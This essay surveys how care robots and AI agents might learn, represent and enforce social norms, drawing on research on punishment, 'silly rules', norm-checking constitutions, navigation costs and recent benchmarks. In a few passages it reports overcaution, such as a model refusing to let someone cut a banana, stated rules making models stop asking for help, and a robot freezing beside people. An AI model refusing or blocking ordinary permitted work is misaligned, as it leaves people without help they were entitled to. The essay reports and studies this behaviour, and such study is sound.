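The Knight essay argues that AI agents should help punish norm violations as well as follow norms themselves. Suppose a retailer hands its purchasing over to AI agents that don't care whether a supplier ignores court orders. The supplier then has less to lose by ignoring them, because there are no human buyers who might take their business elsewhere. This is convincing for commerce, since a lost order does the supplier the same harm whoever cancels it. The care robot might likewise refuse to serve anyone who pushes into the tea queue, as a human assistant would. But it would have to learn how people in that home punish, as well as what they punish. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* points out that informal rules about enforcement vary substantially between societies, so a public telling-off from a robot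 might offend the residents more than the queue-jumping did.

The model gives less reason to worry about a robot that simply fails to object. When a buyer in the model doesn't boycott, others learn something from it, because she chose not to and no boycott can work without her. When a robot doesn't object, people learn only that nobody programmed it to. Residents don't conclude that the armchair rule has lapsed when the home's cat falls asleep on the cushion. There is little evidence so far on whether they would see a robot as more like the cat or more like a neighbour. In Mutzner and colleagues' public goods game, a program that gave nothing did not significantly reduce what the humans gave, though the humans couldn't see who was giving what.

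Casting the robot as the seller is also a problem. The seller behaves well because boycotts cost money, and robots don't have any. The company behind the robot does, so the seller is more like Coco than like one of Coco's machines. On this reading, pedestrians can discipline a delivery company if they broadly agree on what its robots mustn't do and enough of them will stop ordering. A pedestrian who has never ordered anything can't boycott the company, so she needs customers to do it for her.

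The most serious objection is that a stable order need not be a good one, as Hadfield and Weingast acknowledge. If a peasant joins two elite buyers, and a boycott by any two of the three still works, the shared classification can forbid cheating the elite but permit cheating the peasant, and the order will still be stable. A footnote in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014) adds that the rules need protect only those whose help is essential to enforcement. In a nursing home, the people whose help isn't needed for enforcement may include the frailest residents, who can't complain to the manager or move elsewhere.

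Punishment can sustain bad rules as well as good ones, as Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson indicated in the title of their 1992 paper, "Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups". So the third argument gives a robot reason to support an order only as far as that order is worth having. The same limit applies to norms that people are abandoning, which *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* warns that robots could help keep alive.

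### What pointless rules might be for

Among the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil, men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part over a grill, and keep the finished arrows warm. On nine hunting trips, ethnographers found that the men carried 402 arrows and used nine, because they shot most of their game with a shotgun. One man makes longer arrows with bright feathers. The others mock him, and he does not socialise with the rest of the village.

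In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) use the Awá to introduce the idea of silly rules. A rule is *important* if following it directly benefits someone else, as with a speed limit, and *silly* if following it has no direct material effect on anyone else, as with many dress codes. The name is deliberately provocative, since such rules can mean a great deal to the people who follow them. The Awá would think a robot was behaving badly if it learned to make arrows efficiently by skipping the steps that serve no practical purpose.

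Why would a community have such rules? Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that they show people whether others are still enforcing rules at all. Take a newcomer who wants to know whether bystanders will step in if someone steals from her. Theft is rare. Suppose that the rule against it comes up once in 100 encounters, while arbitrary rules about chairs, greetings and the television come up 20 times. She starts with no idea how likely people are to object to a breach, treating every probability as equally plausible. After seeing *n* tests of a rule, in *k* of which people were ready to object, her estimate for the next test is

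(k + 1)/(n + 2).

After 100 encounters, her estimates would be:

| | Tests seen | If people were always ready to object | If they never were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the rule against theft | 1 | 67% | 33% |
| Theft and arbitrary rules | 21 | 96% | 4% |

Without the arbitrary rules, she would need about 2,100 encounters to see as many tests. At 20 encounters a day, that would take 105 days instead of five. With the rules, she also learns any bad news quickly and can lock her door.

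The calculation assumes that each person punishes either every breach or none, so anyone who enforces small rules also enforces big ones. Real people are less consistent, and someone who enforces the television rota may ignore a theft. If the newcomer counted each arbitrary test as a tenth of a serious one, she would have the equivalent of three serious tests, and her estimate in the good case would be 80%. That is still better than 67%, but most of the advantage is gone.

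Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in simulated groups of 100 agents who could leave whenever they liked. Staying was worthwhile if more than half of the members were punishers, and 60% were. When members were already confident of this, silly rules took effort to follow and brought no benefit, and groups with many such rules shrank or collapsed unless the effort was very small.

The researchers then made the members less confident. Everyone still guessed that 60% of members were punishers, but as if from two observations instead of 50. With so little confidence, a member who sees a single unpunished breach lowers the guess to 40%, whereas a confident member lowers it only to 59%. Silly rules now helped, provided that upholding them placed little burden on members. About three-quarters of the groups in which 90% of interactions involved a silly rule survived to the end of the run,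 with an average of 50 members. Groups with few silly rules lost most of their members even if they survived. When only 40% of members were punishers, so that everyone would be better off leaving, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner.

### Practice with harmless berries

A later simulation showed a different benefit. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had programs learn by trial and error to gather berries in a small grid world. Each berry was worth four points, but one of the 24 kinds was poisonous. A hundred steps after eating it, a program began to get only one point per berry. Because of this delay, programs that had to work out the cause alone never learned to avoid the poison.

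In a second version, eating the poisonous berry broke a taboo, and the other players saw the offender change colour. Any player could zap another with a beam, which took 35 points from the target. The shooter gained a net 15 points if the target was an offender and lost 20 if the target was innocent. A third version added a taboo on one harmless berry.

Players with the extra taboo spent less time poisoned. They had more offenders to practise on early in training, so they learned to punish more accurately. Some of the groups without the extra taboo relapsed into zapping innocent players. But punishing lowered the group's score, and the extra taboo raised total scores only in the middle of training. The journal version, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, also reports higher overall returns.

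This result is less applicable to human life than it seems, because the environment supplied the taboos, marked every offender and rewarded players for punishing them. The benefit also came partly from practice in aiming the beam used to punish, and adults in a nursing home already know how to show disapproval.

The berries do illustrate another reason to respect rules that look pointless, which is that some of them serve a purpose. Köster and colleagues mention Latin American groups who add a handful of ash to the pot when they cook maize. Most of them can explain this only as tradition, but the ash helps the body absorb niacin, which prevents pellagra, a potentially fatal disease. The armchair rule might also have a purpose. Perhaps the chair by the window is the only one its occupant can get out of without help, and a robot that has been in the home for a week can't know that.

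### Should a robot keep silly rules?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave open whether a robot helps a community by following its silly rules. They ask whether people would have less information about one another if large numbers of machines, such as driverless cars on a motorway, ignored these rules. They also ask whether robots that enforce silly rules would change what the rules mean.

In their own model, a potential offender keeps a rule only when the bystander would punish a breach, so each act of compliance is evidence about the bystander. A robot that leaves the armchair alone because it is programmed to gives no evidence of whether the residents still care. But if a robot blocks the chair and the residents only grumble in private because they think it's useless to scold a machine, a newcomer may wrongly conclude that nobody defends the rule. Preventing that mistake is a modest reason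 for the robot to comply, and it disappears if newcomers learn to ignore what robots do.

Other considerations can also easily outweigh this reason. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a system that can't tell silly rules from important ones will make two mistakes. It will expect both kinds to vary equally from place to place, but a robot that moves to another nursing home should expect different customs about chairs and much the same view of theft. It will also compromise on all rules equally when it can't keep every one. If a resident collapses on the far side of the tea queue, the robot should push straight through, and the people in the queue would be appalled if it waited its turn.

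## How are norms built into a robot?

A resident died in the night, and her family is sitting in the lounge. The care robot has to take painkillers to a man whose room is on the far side of that lounge. It usually rolls straight through and announces itself at the door. A care assistant would look in and then take the longer route, wait a few minutes, or slip past with a quiet apology. To choose well, she needs to know that the family is grieving, that grieving people should be left in peace, how soon the man needs his painkillers, and whether the longer route is open.

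Engineers can build norms into a robot in several ways, which can be combined. They can write rules for its planning software, write principles in English for a language model to check, let the robot learn from what people do and write, or make it penalize routes that pass close to people. In every case, the robot's software needs some way to represent a norm, or at least its effects.

### What the robot has to represent

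*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* defines a norm as an instruction to perform, or not perform, a given action in a given context, provided that enough people in the community (i) follow the instruction and (ii) demand that others follow it. An agent has the norm if it knows both (i) and (ii). Having a norm in this sense doesn't require complying with it, so a robot could have the norm of keeping quiet around mourners and still make noise near them.

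Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, turn this definition into a list of five items:

N = ⟨S, C, A, D, P⟩

S is the community, C the context and A the action. D is how strongly the community forbids or requires the action, from −1 (strictest prohibition) through 0 (permitted) to +1 (strictest requirement). P is how far people comply. With invented numbers, one norm for the lounge would be ⟨this nursing home, near people in mourning, speaking loudly, −0.7, 0.95⟩.

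D and P need separate entries because one can be high while the other is low. People may go on demanding something that fewer and fewer of them do, or nearly all do something that hardly anyone insists on. English speakers largely agree on how to rank phrases such as "frowned upon" and "forbidden" by strength, so a robot could estimate D from the words people use to correct it. But a robot also has to make trade-offs between norms, and a rating of how strong a word sounds doesn't show how much of one norm people would sacrifice for another.

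Requirements and prohibitions also affect a robot's planning differently. A requirement gives the robot a goal, while a prohibition makes it abandon one. The things a robot mustn't do in a lounge are endless, and checking every possible action against all of them could take far too much computation. Malle, Bello and Scheutz therefore suggest that the robot work mainly from the short list of things it is supposed to do in its current context, and ask about any goal that isn't on it.

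That only helps if the robot knows what context it is in. It could classify the whole scene ("a family in mourning") and load the norms for it. Or it could react to separate features, such as someone crying or a drawn curtain, each linked to its own norms. Both methods can fail in the lounge. If there are teacups on the table, a robot that classifies the scene may mistake it for an ordinary afternoon tea, and one that reacts to separate features may respond to the cups by offering refills.

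In 2019, Malle, Bello and Scheutz thought that machines could not recognise contexts defined by people's relationships to each other. Models that process images as well as text have since made this much easier. But grief isn't always visible, and a family sitting in silence may just be tired after a long drive. The best evidence that they are grieving is last night's death, which the robot can't see in the room. It could learn of the death from the home's records, which would intrude somewhat on the residents' privacy, or from a nurse.

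### Asking people what the norms are

Someone also has to find out which norms apply. Malle and colleagues tested two ways of asking people. In the first experiment, 80 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, looked at photographs of places such as a library, a beach and a boardroom. They had a minute per picture to type what one is "supposed to do here" or, in the other version of the task, "not allowed to do here".

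People named about four to seven norms per picture. On average, 77% of people named the most popular requirement for a place, but agreement fell quickly further down the list. The requirements were also very specific to each place. Malle and colleagues took the ten most popular requirements for each of eight places, and 70 of these 80 appeared in the list for only one place, compared with 37 of the 80 most popular prohibitions.

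In the second experiment, 100 people saw a picture of a place and 14 actions, half from that place's list and half from other places, and decided which ones applied. More than 90% accepted a place's own requirements, while about half accepted requirements from elsewhere. The gap was much smaller for prohibitions, at roughly 80% against 70%. People also recognised a place's own requirements fastest.

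Malle and colleagues conclude that a robot must know what it is supposed to do in every context it enters, because people will think of this first and expect it. The results also suggest that the robot could use one general list of prohibitions in every room. But asking people to confirm norms is risky if half of them will agree to one that belongs to a different context. Photographs will also elicit only the norms typical of a kind of room, so people shown a picture of the common room wouldn't mention that the armchair by the window is taken.

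The answers are therefore only a starting point, which Malle and colleagues call the Starting Norm Base. For a robot that assists nurses, they would add training materials, hospital manuals and interviews. The robot, which at first is only a text program, then plays the Norm Learning Game. Someone gives it a task, such as taking Ms Jones her medication. It proposes a series of actions, and people from the community correct it.

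People training the robot might tell it that it has mistaken the context ("This isn't a normal visit, they've just lost their mother"), missed a norm ("Ask a nurse before you go in there"), or misjudged the strength of its norms ("Keeping quiet matters more than announcing yourself"). Later rounds take place in virtual reality, and the robot keeps updating its norms after it starts work. Practising this way teaches it prohibitions that it would seldom see anyone break in a well-behaved home, without exposing a real family to its mistakes. Malle and colleagues had not fully tested the method in 2020. The method also does not settle who corrects the robot, and therefore whose norms it learns.

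### Rules in a planner

Planning software often treats a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the robot can take, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each change of state. The software searches for the actions that earn the most reward over time. If the only rewards are for delivering painkillers quickly, the robot will go through the lounge.

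Malle and colleagues propose to make norms count by charging the robot for breaking them. They don't reward it for keeping them, because it would then collect endless rewards for all the things it isn't doing wrong. Even speed becomes a norm, with a mild strength of perhaps 0.3. In the simplest version, a plan costs the sum of the strengths of the norms it breaks:

cost = Σ |D|

In an invented example, delivering an urgent dose on time has a strength of 0.9, not speaking loudly near mourners has 0.7, not cutting through their gathering has 0.6, and being efficient has 0.3. If the dose isn't urgent, the strength for delivering it on time drops to 0.2.

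| Plan | What it breaks | Cost, urgent dose | Cost, dose that can wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross with the usual announcement | Gathering, quiet | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Cross and speak softly | Gathering | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Wait until the family leaves | Punctuality, efficiency | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Take the long corridor | Efficiency | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The robot takes the long corridor. If that is locked, it crosses softly when the dose is urgent and waits when it isn't. A good care assistant might do the same, but the robot makes these choices only because the penalties assigned to each breach happen to suit this case. Adding up penalties can also let several trivial breaches outweigh a serious one. Five small discourtesies at 0.2 each would add up to more than the penalty for bringing an urgent dose late. Malle and colleagues suggest that the robot consult a supervisor before making some of these trade-offs.

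Norms can also apply over a period of time, as when the robot should stay quiet until it has left the lounge. Malle, Bello and Scheutz describe an algorithm that Daniel Kasenberg and Matthias Scheutz developed for such cases. It represents norms in a logic that can express "until" and "always", and it penalizes a breach more the stronger the norm is and the longer the breach lasts.

Rules can also work as fixed limits instead of penalties. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) applies legal rules to a robot's plan before the robot moves. A world model, a program that has learned to predict the results of actions, forecasts the scene after each step. This forecast supplies the facts for the legal rules, which then restrict what the robot may do. The method fails when the forecast is wrong. For example, the world model may predict that a cube will stop on a permitted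 square when the robot's push sends it onto a forbidden one.

One legal conclusion can also correspond to many limits on movement. "Don't disturb mourners" might mean staying two metres away, keeping below a certain volume, or staying out of sight, and a programmer has to choose. Rules also don't cover cases that the people who wrote them forgot. If nobody wrote a rule about mourning, the robot will cross the lounge as it does every day.

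### Principles that a language model checks

Roboticists asked in 2009 about building Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics into robots objected that the laws "are in English – how the heck do you program that?" *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) recalls this objection and points out that language models have made it out of date. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (Ng and Kasneci, 2026) describes how such models are moving social robots from scripted roles towards companionship and assistance with some autonomy.

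Google DeepMind gave AutoRT, its system for collecting robot training data, a "Robot Constitution". According to OODA Loop, this was a set of prompts instructing the language model to avoid tasks involving humans or animals, among other things. Avoiding tasks that involve humans makes sense for a robot practising in an office, but it would rule out nearly everything a care robot does.

Sermanet and colleagues, who also work at Google DeepMind, use longer constitutions, and software writes most of them. The software starts with an ordinary photograph from a robot's camera. One model suggests a change that would make the scene hazardous, such as adding a small child, and another edits the picture. The first model then writes instructions that would be good or bad in that scene, along with rules that forbid the bad ones. Finally, the software combines the rules into a constitution, leaving out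 any that repeat or contradict those already in it.

The software also amends its own rules. It generates a case in which a rule gives the wrong answer, rewrites the rule to cover that case, and repeats this until it finds no more such cases. For example, Asimov's ban on injuring humans would stop a robot surgeon from operating, so an amended version requires the robot to minimise harm instead.

To use a constitution, the engineers paste it into the model's prompt along with a camera image, a description of the situation and the proposed action, and ask whether the action violates the constitution. The model answers yes or no. In the fuller version, it also gives a reason, cites the rule and suggests a fix.

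One of these constitutions contains three rules that bear on the lounge. The robot should avoid causing people distress, which favours the long corridor. It should also "obtain consent before performing any actions", which could send it up to the family to ask whether it may pass. And it should seek guidance from supervisors in unfamiliar situations, which would mean calling a nurse. A model with good sense would ignore the consent rule here, but that decision would come from its good sense, not from the constitution. Sermanet and colleagues accept that constitutions need to be combined with common sense. In a live demonstration, their model refused to let someone cut a banana because it took the banana to be fragile.

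Sermanet and colleagues measured how often Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024, matched people's judgements about whether an instruction was undesirable. It matched them 83.6% of the time without a constitution of rules and 87.7% of the time with the one that did best overall. That constitution is about 300,000 characters long, which slows the robot down.

The gap was much wider, at 33.6% against 80.9%, when the model was prompted to swap good and bad but still obey any constitution it had. However, that comparison is unfair to the model without a constitution, which had to answer a vaguer question. Written rules seem to help a little when a model already behaves well, and possibly a lot when somebody has tampered with it. Most of the test cases also concerned injuries and hazards, so they provide little evidence about manners.

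Today's models seem to follow stated household rules. *LUDIUS* (2026) took 57 cases in which a model had passed a test with the house rules in its prompt, then reversed the rules. The models passed 56 of the reversed cases, so they were not just relying on what households usually do. If the nursing home wrote "take the long corridor when the lounge curtains are drawn", a current model would probably comply.

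Vaguer rules are harder to build into a robot. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that even people struggle to interpret rules in ordinary language consistently, and that this may be harder still for AI. A robot could interpret "Don't cause distress" as forbidding it to enter the lounge at all, or as allowing it in as long as nobody cries.

Google DeepMind has since put more weight on reasoning and layers of protection. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) combines "thinking about safety before acting" with simpler systems that prevent collisions. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) reports that training models to reason before answering made them better at following safety constraints. According to *ARC* (2026), the same research found that leading models of 2025 broke at least 30% of constraints when they had to consider the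 robot's body, physics and images together.

The current version came out in July 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a reasoning model that plans the task and a second model that turns the plan into movement. A new test measures whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe actions and asks for human help when it is unsure. Asking for help would be useful in the nursing home, provided the robot asks a nurse and not the widower. But the home couldn't use this model to deliver painkillers, because its model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026), tells users not to use it for safety-critical work in settings such as healthcare.

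Sermanet and colleagues also proposed a separate "safety brain", which would check every command from the robot's main model before the robot carried it out. They did not build it, but they tested a second model that checked commands in a small set of driving scenes. With some prompts and constitutions, it caught all the dangerous commands. Such a check can block a bad action but can't suggest a more considerate one, so it might stop the loud announcement and leave the robot standing silently in the doorway.

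### Learning from what people do and write

The robot could also learn norms as the new resident does. Malle, Bello and Scheutz list four kinds of evidence: explicit instructions, patterns of behaviour, the consequences of behaviour, and approval or disapproval. At an ice-cream stand, for example, an observer can tell that queueing is a norm and not just a popular preference, because people queue in much the same way and wait even though they would rather have their ice cream at once. Similarly, a robot that saw busy care assistants take the long corridor past the mourning family could infer that they had a reason other than convenience.

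In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a program observes people's choices and works out which rewards would explain them. One common version assumes that people choose an option with probability proportional to

e^R

where R is the option's reward. Suppose that on ordinary days staff cross the lounge in 95 of 100 trips and go round in five. The program concludes that going round is worth ln(5/95), or about 2.9 points less than crossing. When a family is mourning, they go round in eight of ten trips, so going round is now worth ln(8/2), or about 1.4 points more. A robot that copied these preferences would usually go round too.

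Ten trips is not much evidence, though. If one more assistant had crossed, the difference would have dropped from 1.4 to 0.8. Rare situations provide little data, and a household is unlikely to want this one repeated to collect more. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) concludes more generally that no training pipeline will cover every situation a robot may meet.

The program also doesn't learn why people went round. They may have been showing respect or feeling awkward, or the family's chairs may have been in the way. If it was the chairs, the robot will cross as soon as it sees a gap. The program can also misjudge behaviour that depends on a person's role. Malle, Bello and Scheutz warn that a program watching a classroom would conclude that the teacher was breaking the students' rules. A robot that watched a nurse sit down and hold somebody's hand could make the opposite mistake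 and copy her.

A robot could also learn norms by trial and error, from people's approval and disapproval. But people rarely praise anyone for following a norm, and they object only after someone has broken one. To learn how loud is too loud around a grieving family, for example, the robot might have to disturb them first. It could practise in a simulated home instead, but simulating the family's reactions realistically may be as hard as writing down the norms.

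A robot that uses a language model probably doesn't have to be told that mourners want quiet, but it does have to be told that staff at a particular care home take families to the small lounge after a death. It may also have learned manners that suit people better than machines. A care assistant who stops to say "I'm so sorry for your loss" is being kind, but the same words from a passing robot trolley could be grotesque.

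Malle, Bello and Scheutz make a more basic objection, that most of these methods teach a robot how to act without teaching it any norms. Such a robot can't explain what it did or notice when two norms conflict. Language models can now produce fluent explanations, but the reason given may not be what produced the action. Malle, Bello and Scheutz recommend giving the robot an initial set of norms and letting it revise them from experience.

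### Fuzzy rules and a language model

In *SONAR*, Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad (2024) describe a hybrid of this kind that they tested on a real robot, the small humanoid Nao. Separate programs handle the robot's vision, speech and posture, and another collects their data every 0.2 seconds. A central program tracks the robot's beliefs, goals and current plans, and selects its actions. A small language model writes most of what the robot says.

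The norms come in three forms. Some are rules for interpreting the situation ("if the distance is low, the situation is very likely to be personal"). Others adjust the robot's manner, such as by lowering its voice when the situation is personal. The rest are obligations and prohibitions, such as an obligation to greet anyone who comes within a sociable distance.

The first two kinds mostly use *fuzzy logic*, in which something can belong partly to a category. A distance of two metres might count as "low" to a degree of 0.8 and "medium" to a degree of 0.2. Suppose that a low distance calls for 40% volume and a medium one for 60%. A simple weighted average then gives

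0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 60 = 44%.

SONAR uses a more elaborate calculation, but the effect is similar. The robot's voice gets louder gradually as people move away, instead of jumping in volume at an arbitrary distance.

SONAR can also learn what words like "medium" mean locally. If people in one home stand closer together than people in another, it shifts its definition of a "medium" distance towards the average it observes, and widens or narrows the range to match how much people vary. In simulations it did this from fairly little data. But it doesn't learn new rules this way, so if it starts without a rule about mourners, it won't acquire one by observing people.

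Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad switched this learning off for their trial with people. Twenty-five adults at Delft University of Technology each talked to the robot twice, once with its social rules running and once as a plain chatbot. With the rules, it greeted 96% of them properly, but when they showed interest in an object, it responded correctly only 52% of the time. Across five tasks, it succeeded 77% of the time. Its replies took 1.9 seconds on average, compared with 1.5 for the chatbot.

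One task tested whether the robot would behave like a subordinate when somebody put on a captain's hat. It always did, but 11 times at the wrong moment, sometimes because it had seen the hat lying on the table. A robot that took a box of tissues as a sign of mourning would have the same problem.

People found the robot more sociable and considerate when it had the rules than when it didn't. But the rules also made it take more initiative in conversation, so the trial doesn't show how much of the difference was due to norms.

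Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad wrote their rules for friendly conversation, and these would be unsuitable for relatives mourning in the lounge. The robot would greet each relative who came within a sociable distance, ask a question if nobody spoke for a while, and ask about any sadness it detected on someone's face. It would need a way to recognise mourning, a rule to lower its voice there, and a prohibition on greeting and small talk. The designers chose rules that did not conflict and gave greeting the highest priority, so they would also have to let the new prohibition override it.

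### Keeping a polite distance

The remaining method doesn't represent norms as rules at all. In *socially aware navigation*, the robot plans its route much as a satnav does, by adding up the cost of each step and choosing the cheapest path, but it pays extra for being rude. A typical formula is

cost = Σ [ℓ + a Σ e^(−d²/2σ²) + b·g + c·s]

where the outer sum runs over the steps of the route and the inner one over the people nearby. The terms are:

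- ℓ, the length of the step;
- d, the distance to a person, and σ, which sets how far that person's space extends;
- g, which is 1 if the step takes the robot between people who are together, and 0 otherwise;
- s, which is 1 if the robot passes somebody on the side that local people don't use, and 0 otherwise.

The weights a, b and c set how much each kind of rudeness matters. Designers can learn them from recordings of pedestrians or choose them by hand. For personal distance, many start from the anthropologist Edward Hall's 1960s estimate that the personal zone of the Americans he studied ran from roughly half a metre to 1.2 metres. Some designs also extend the zone in front of a walking person so that the robot avoids cutting across their path.

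Suppose σ is 1 metre, *a* is 5 and *b* is 8, and the robot comes near each of four relatives for one step. The straight path through the lounge is 10 metres long and passes between them, 1 metre from each. Closeness adds 4 × 5 × 0.61, or about 12, and splitting the group adds 8, for a total of 30. The corridor is empty and 25 metres long, so its total is 25, and the robot takes the corridor.

But if the room is wide enough for the robot to keep to the wall, 2 metres from everyone, closeness adds less than 3 to the path's length of 12 metres. The total is about 15, so the robot crosses the room. It would do the same whether the four people were mourning or celebrating a birthday, because the formula includes distances and groups but not what people are doing. If the robot received that information from another source, it could double both σ and *a* for mourners. The total for the path along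 the wall would then be about 36, and the robot would take the corridor.

If it also penalizes time, the same kind of planner can work out when to wait. It can't lower the robot's voice, because it only controls movement. In a crowd, every path may carry such a high penalty that the robot stops completely, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a humanoid that stops deliberately, as a safety feature, when a person is nearby and resumes work once the area is clear. In the lounge, that robot might not move until the mourners left, which would delay the painkillers for the man down the corridor.

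A language model could supply the missing judgement by reading the scene and setting the weights, while the route planner handled the geometry. Somebody would still have to decide what "be discreet" means in metres and decibels. A much simpler option for this room would be to give the nurses a button that closes the lounge to the robot for an hour. The planner would then treat the doorway as a wall and send the robot down the long corridor. If the corridor was locked, the robot could call a nurse to carry the painkillers through.

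## Can today's AI pick up norms that nobody states?

A robot run by a current language model has already learned that people queue for tea, but it has to learn about the armchair on the spot. Acting on a common norm and learning a local one are separate abilities. The first mainly requires the model to recognize that a norm it has already learned applies to the scene in front of it. Learning a local norm requires normative competence, because the rule is new to the model. Researchers have tested models' grasp of common norms for years, but have only recently begun to test whether models can learn new ones.

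### Familiar norms on an ordinary errand

*NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on errands in 550 simulated scenes, each involving a norm that the instruction left out. For example, the instruction might be to reach a rubbish bin across a road, with no mention of the zebra crossing nearby. The model saw each scene from a first-person viewpoint and planned what to do from a fixed menu of actions, such as walking to an object, picking it up or speaking to somebody. It could always complete the errand with or without breaking the norm.

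The scenes cover eleven tasks, with 50 scenes each, and five kinds of norm:

- *public rules*: using the crossing, waiting in a queue;
- *etiquette and interaction*: not interrupting a conversation to ask for directions, speaking to somebody who is in the way, walking up to people before talking to them;
- *resource responsibility*: turning off the tap, putting a shared mop back, washing a dish after eating from it;
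- *privacy and ownership*: keeping out of a private bedroom, not taking a friend's things without permission;
- *social relationships*: giving a tired grandparent the seat.

The researchers ran every scene under three conditions. The model got the errand alone, the errand with a broad hint ("Please follow traffic rules"), or the errand with the rule spelled out. The combined results for GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro were:

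| | Kept the norm | Kept the norm and did the errand |
|---|---|---|
| Errand alone | 24.7% | 20.3% |
| Broad hint | 43.9% | 34.5% |
| Rule spelled out | 63.8% | 50.6% |

With no hint, the models did the errand in 67.4% of runs. In nearly half of all runs, they did the errand but broke the norm in the process.

Gemini 3 Pro seems to break norms because it fails to pick out the facts that matter in a scene, rather than because it lacks the norms. It followed the norm in 21.6% of scenes without help, but in 67.1% when Zhao and colleagues described the relevant facts, such as that the tap was running. Spelling out the rule raised this only slightly further, to 70.4%. Giving the model five general norms retrieved from a database of more than 150,000 hardly helped (24.5%), although nobody checked whether those five were relevant.

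Some of the "facts" were hints, though, and bare facts would probably have helped less. The description for the bedroom scenes included an instruction for the model to consider whether it should go in, and the one for the bread scenes included a reminder that eating would dirty the plate and that there was a sink nearby.

The models did worst on norms that apply after the errand is finished. Without a hint, they never put the mop back and never washed the dish. A model told to clean the floor may stop once the floor is clean. That would be a problem in a care robot, because much of being considerate in a shared room is what people do after they finish something, such as pushing in a chair.

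Even when the instruction told them not to cut in, the models joined the back of the queue in only 32.0% of scenes, slightly less often than with the broad hint. Ignorance of the rule can't explain this, but the models may have had trouble turning it into moves that the simulator would accept. So models don't always obey stated rules as reliably as they did in *LUDIUS*.

Stating a rule can also make a model overcautious. When instructed not to interrupt conversations, the models followed that norm in 92.7% of scenes, up from 68.7%. But the share of scenes in which they also asked somebody for directions fell from 56.0% to 42.7%.

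### Real photographs and video

Simulated scenes are tidy, so these results are worth checking against pictures of real life. *RobotEQ* (Fang, Lian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could judge if a proposed action was proper, using 2,035 scenes from a robot's viewpoint. Of these, 223 were real photographs and the rest were computer-generated. GPT-5.5 scored 73.9 out of 100 and people scored 89.6, with proper and improper actions weighted equally.

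GPT-5.5 did particularly well on politeness and privacy. Most models did worse at taking people's unstated feelings into account. GPT-5.5's mistakes included being too forceful, such as approving of loudly ordering a child away from dangerous medicine, and being too cautious, such as hesitating over closing the bedroom door on a man who was changing. Providing documents about social norms helped several weaker models but not GPT-5.5. That fits the finding in the simulated errands that the strongest models already have enough general knowledge of norms.

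The human score calls for caution because the people who set the standard had advanced degrees and a background in AI, and Fang and colleagues say they lacked cultural diversity. It is unknown whether nursing home residents would agree with them about the bedroom door.

A photograph also leaves out timing, which matters a lot in manners. A resident who lifts an empty cup may want more tea, or may be about to put the cup on the tray. A good care assistant waits half a second to find out. To test how models handle timing, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AIRIS*, wrote 8,000 questions about 357 first-person video clips of people shopping, working and meeting each other. For most questions, the models saw only what had happened up to the moment of the question.

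The best of the 45 models tested scored about 0.9 out of 1 at judging, once an exchange was over, whether people had behaved properly. But most people in the clips had behaved properly, so a model could score well by approving of nearly everything. On a measure that rewards catching breaches, the top score was only 0.59.

The models also guessed people's intentions too early. When experts couldn't yet tell what somebody wanted, the right answer was that there wasn't enough evidence. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model overall, named a specific intention in 42% of these cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 57%. A robot that guessed too early could take away someone's cup while they were still reaching for the teapot.

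On the hardest measure, the model had to decide correctly whether to step in, what kind of action to take, exactly what to do, and what anything it said should achieve. No model got all of this right more than 14.7% of the time.

That is worse than it sounds, because the scores suggest that a robot that never stepped in would have got 14.4%. Three small models share that score, and also share a score of 0.126 for deciding when to step in. If staying out of it is right in 14.4% of cases, a model that always stays out scores

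2 × 0.144 / (1 + 0.144) = 0.252

on recognising those cases and zero on recognising the others, which averages 0.126. So the best model in the test did hardly better than standing still. The answer key may have been part of the problem, since there is often more than one decent way to respond to a person and strict marking accepts only one.

### Learning a rule that exists nowhere else

None of these tests shows whether a model could learn about the armchair, because testing that requires a rule the model cannot have seen before. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 invented rules, made arbitrary so that remembering ordinary manners would not help.

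Each rule governs a small community in a café laid out on a grid. A language model controls the newcomer, which shares the café with five to nine simulated people in orange, green or blue shirts. The newcomer has its own task, such as taking a seat and then leaving, and on every turn it can move one square or wait. Anyone can break the rule, but everyone then sees a red cross over the rule-breaker for one turn. At least one of the other characters ignores the rule during this period, so there are always some breaches to learn from.

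The newcomer has 200 turns to learn. After each one, it writes down what it thinks the rule is and how confident it is. The researchers then test its final guess, which it can no longer change, in three new runs in the café and three in a different place, such as a library or a bank. In each of these runs, the shortest route breaks the rule. A run counts as a success only if the newcomer finishes its task without ever breaking the rule, so it fails if it ignores the rule or just stands in a corner to avoid breaking it.

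The success rates in the café were:

| What the rule governs | Example | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where people may go | Nobody may leave by the left door | 69.4% | 69.4% | 36.1% |
| How or when they move | People may move only on even-numbered turns | 48.5% | 45.5% | 0.0% |
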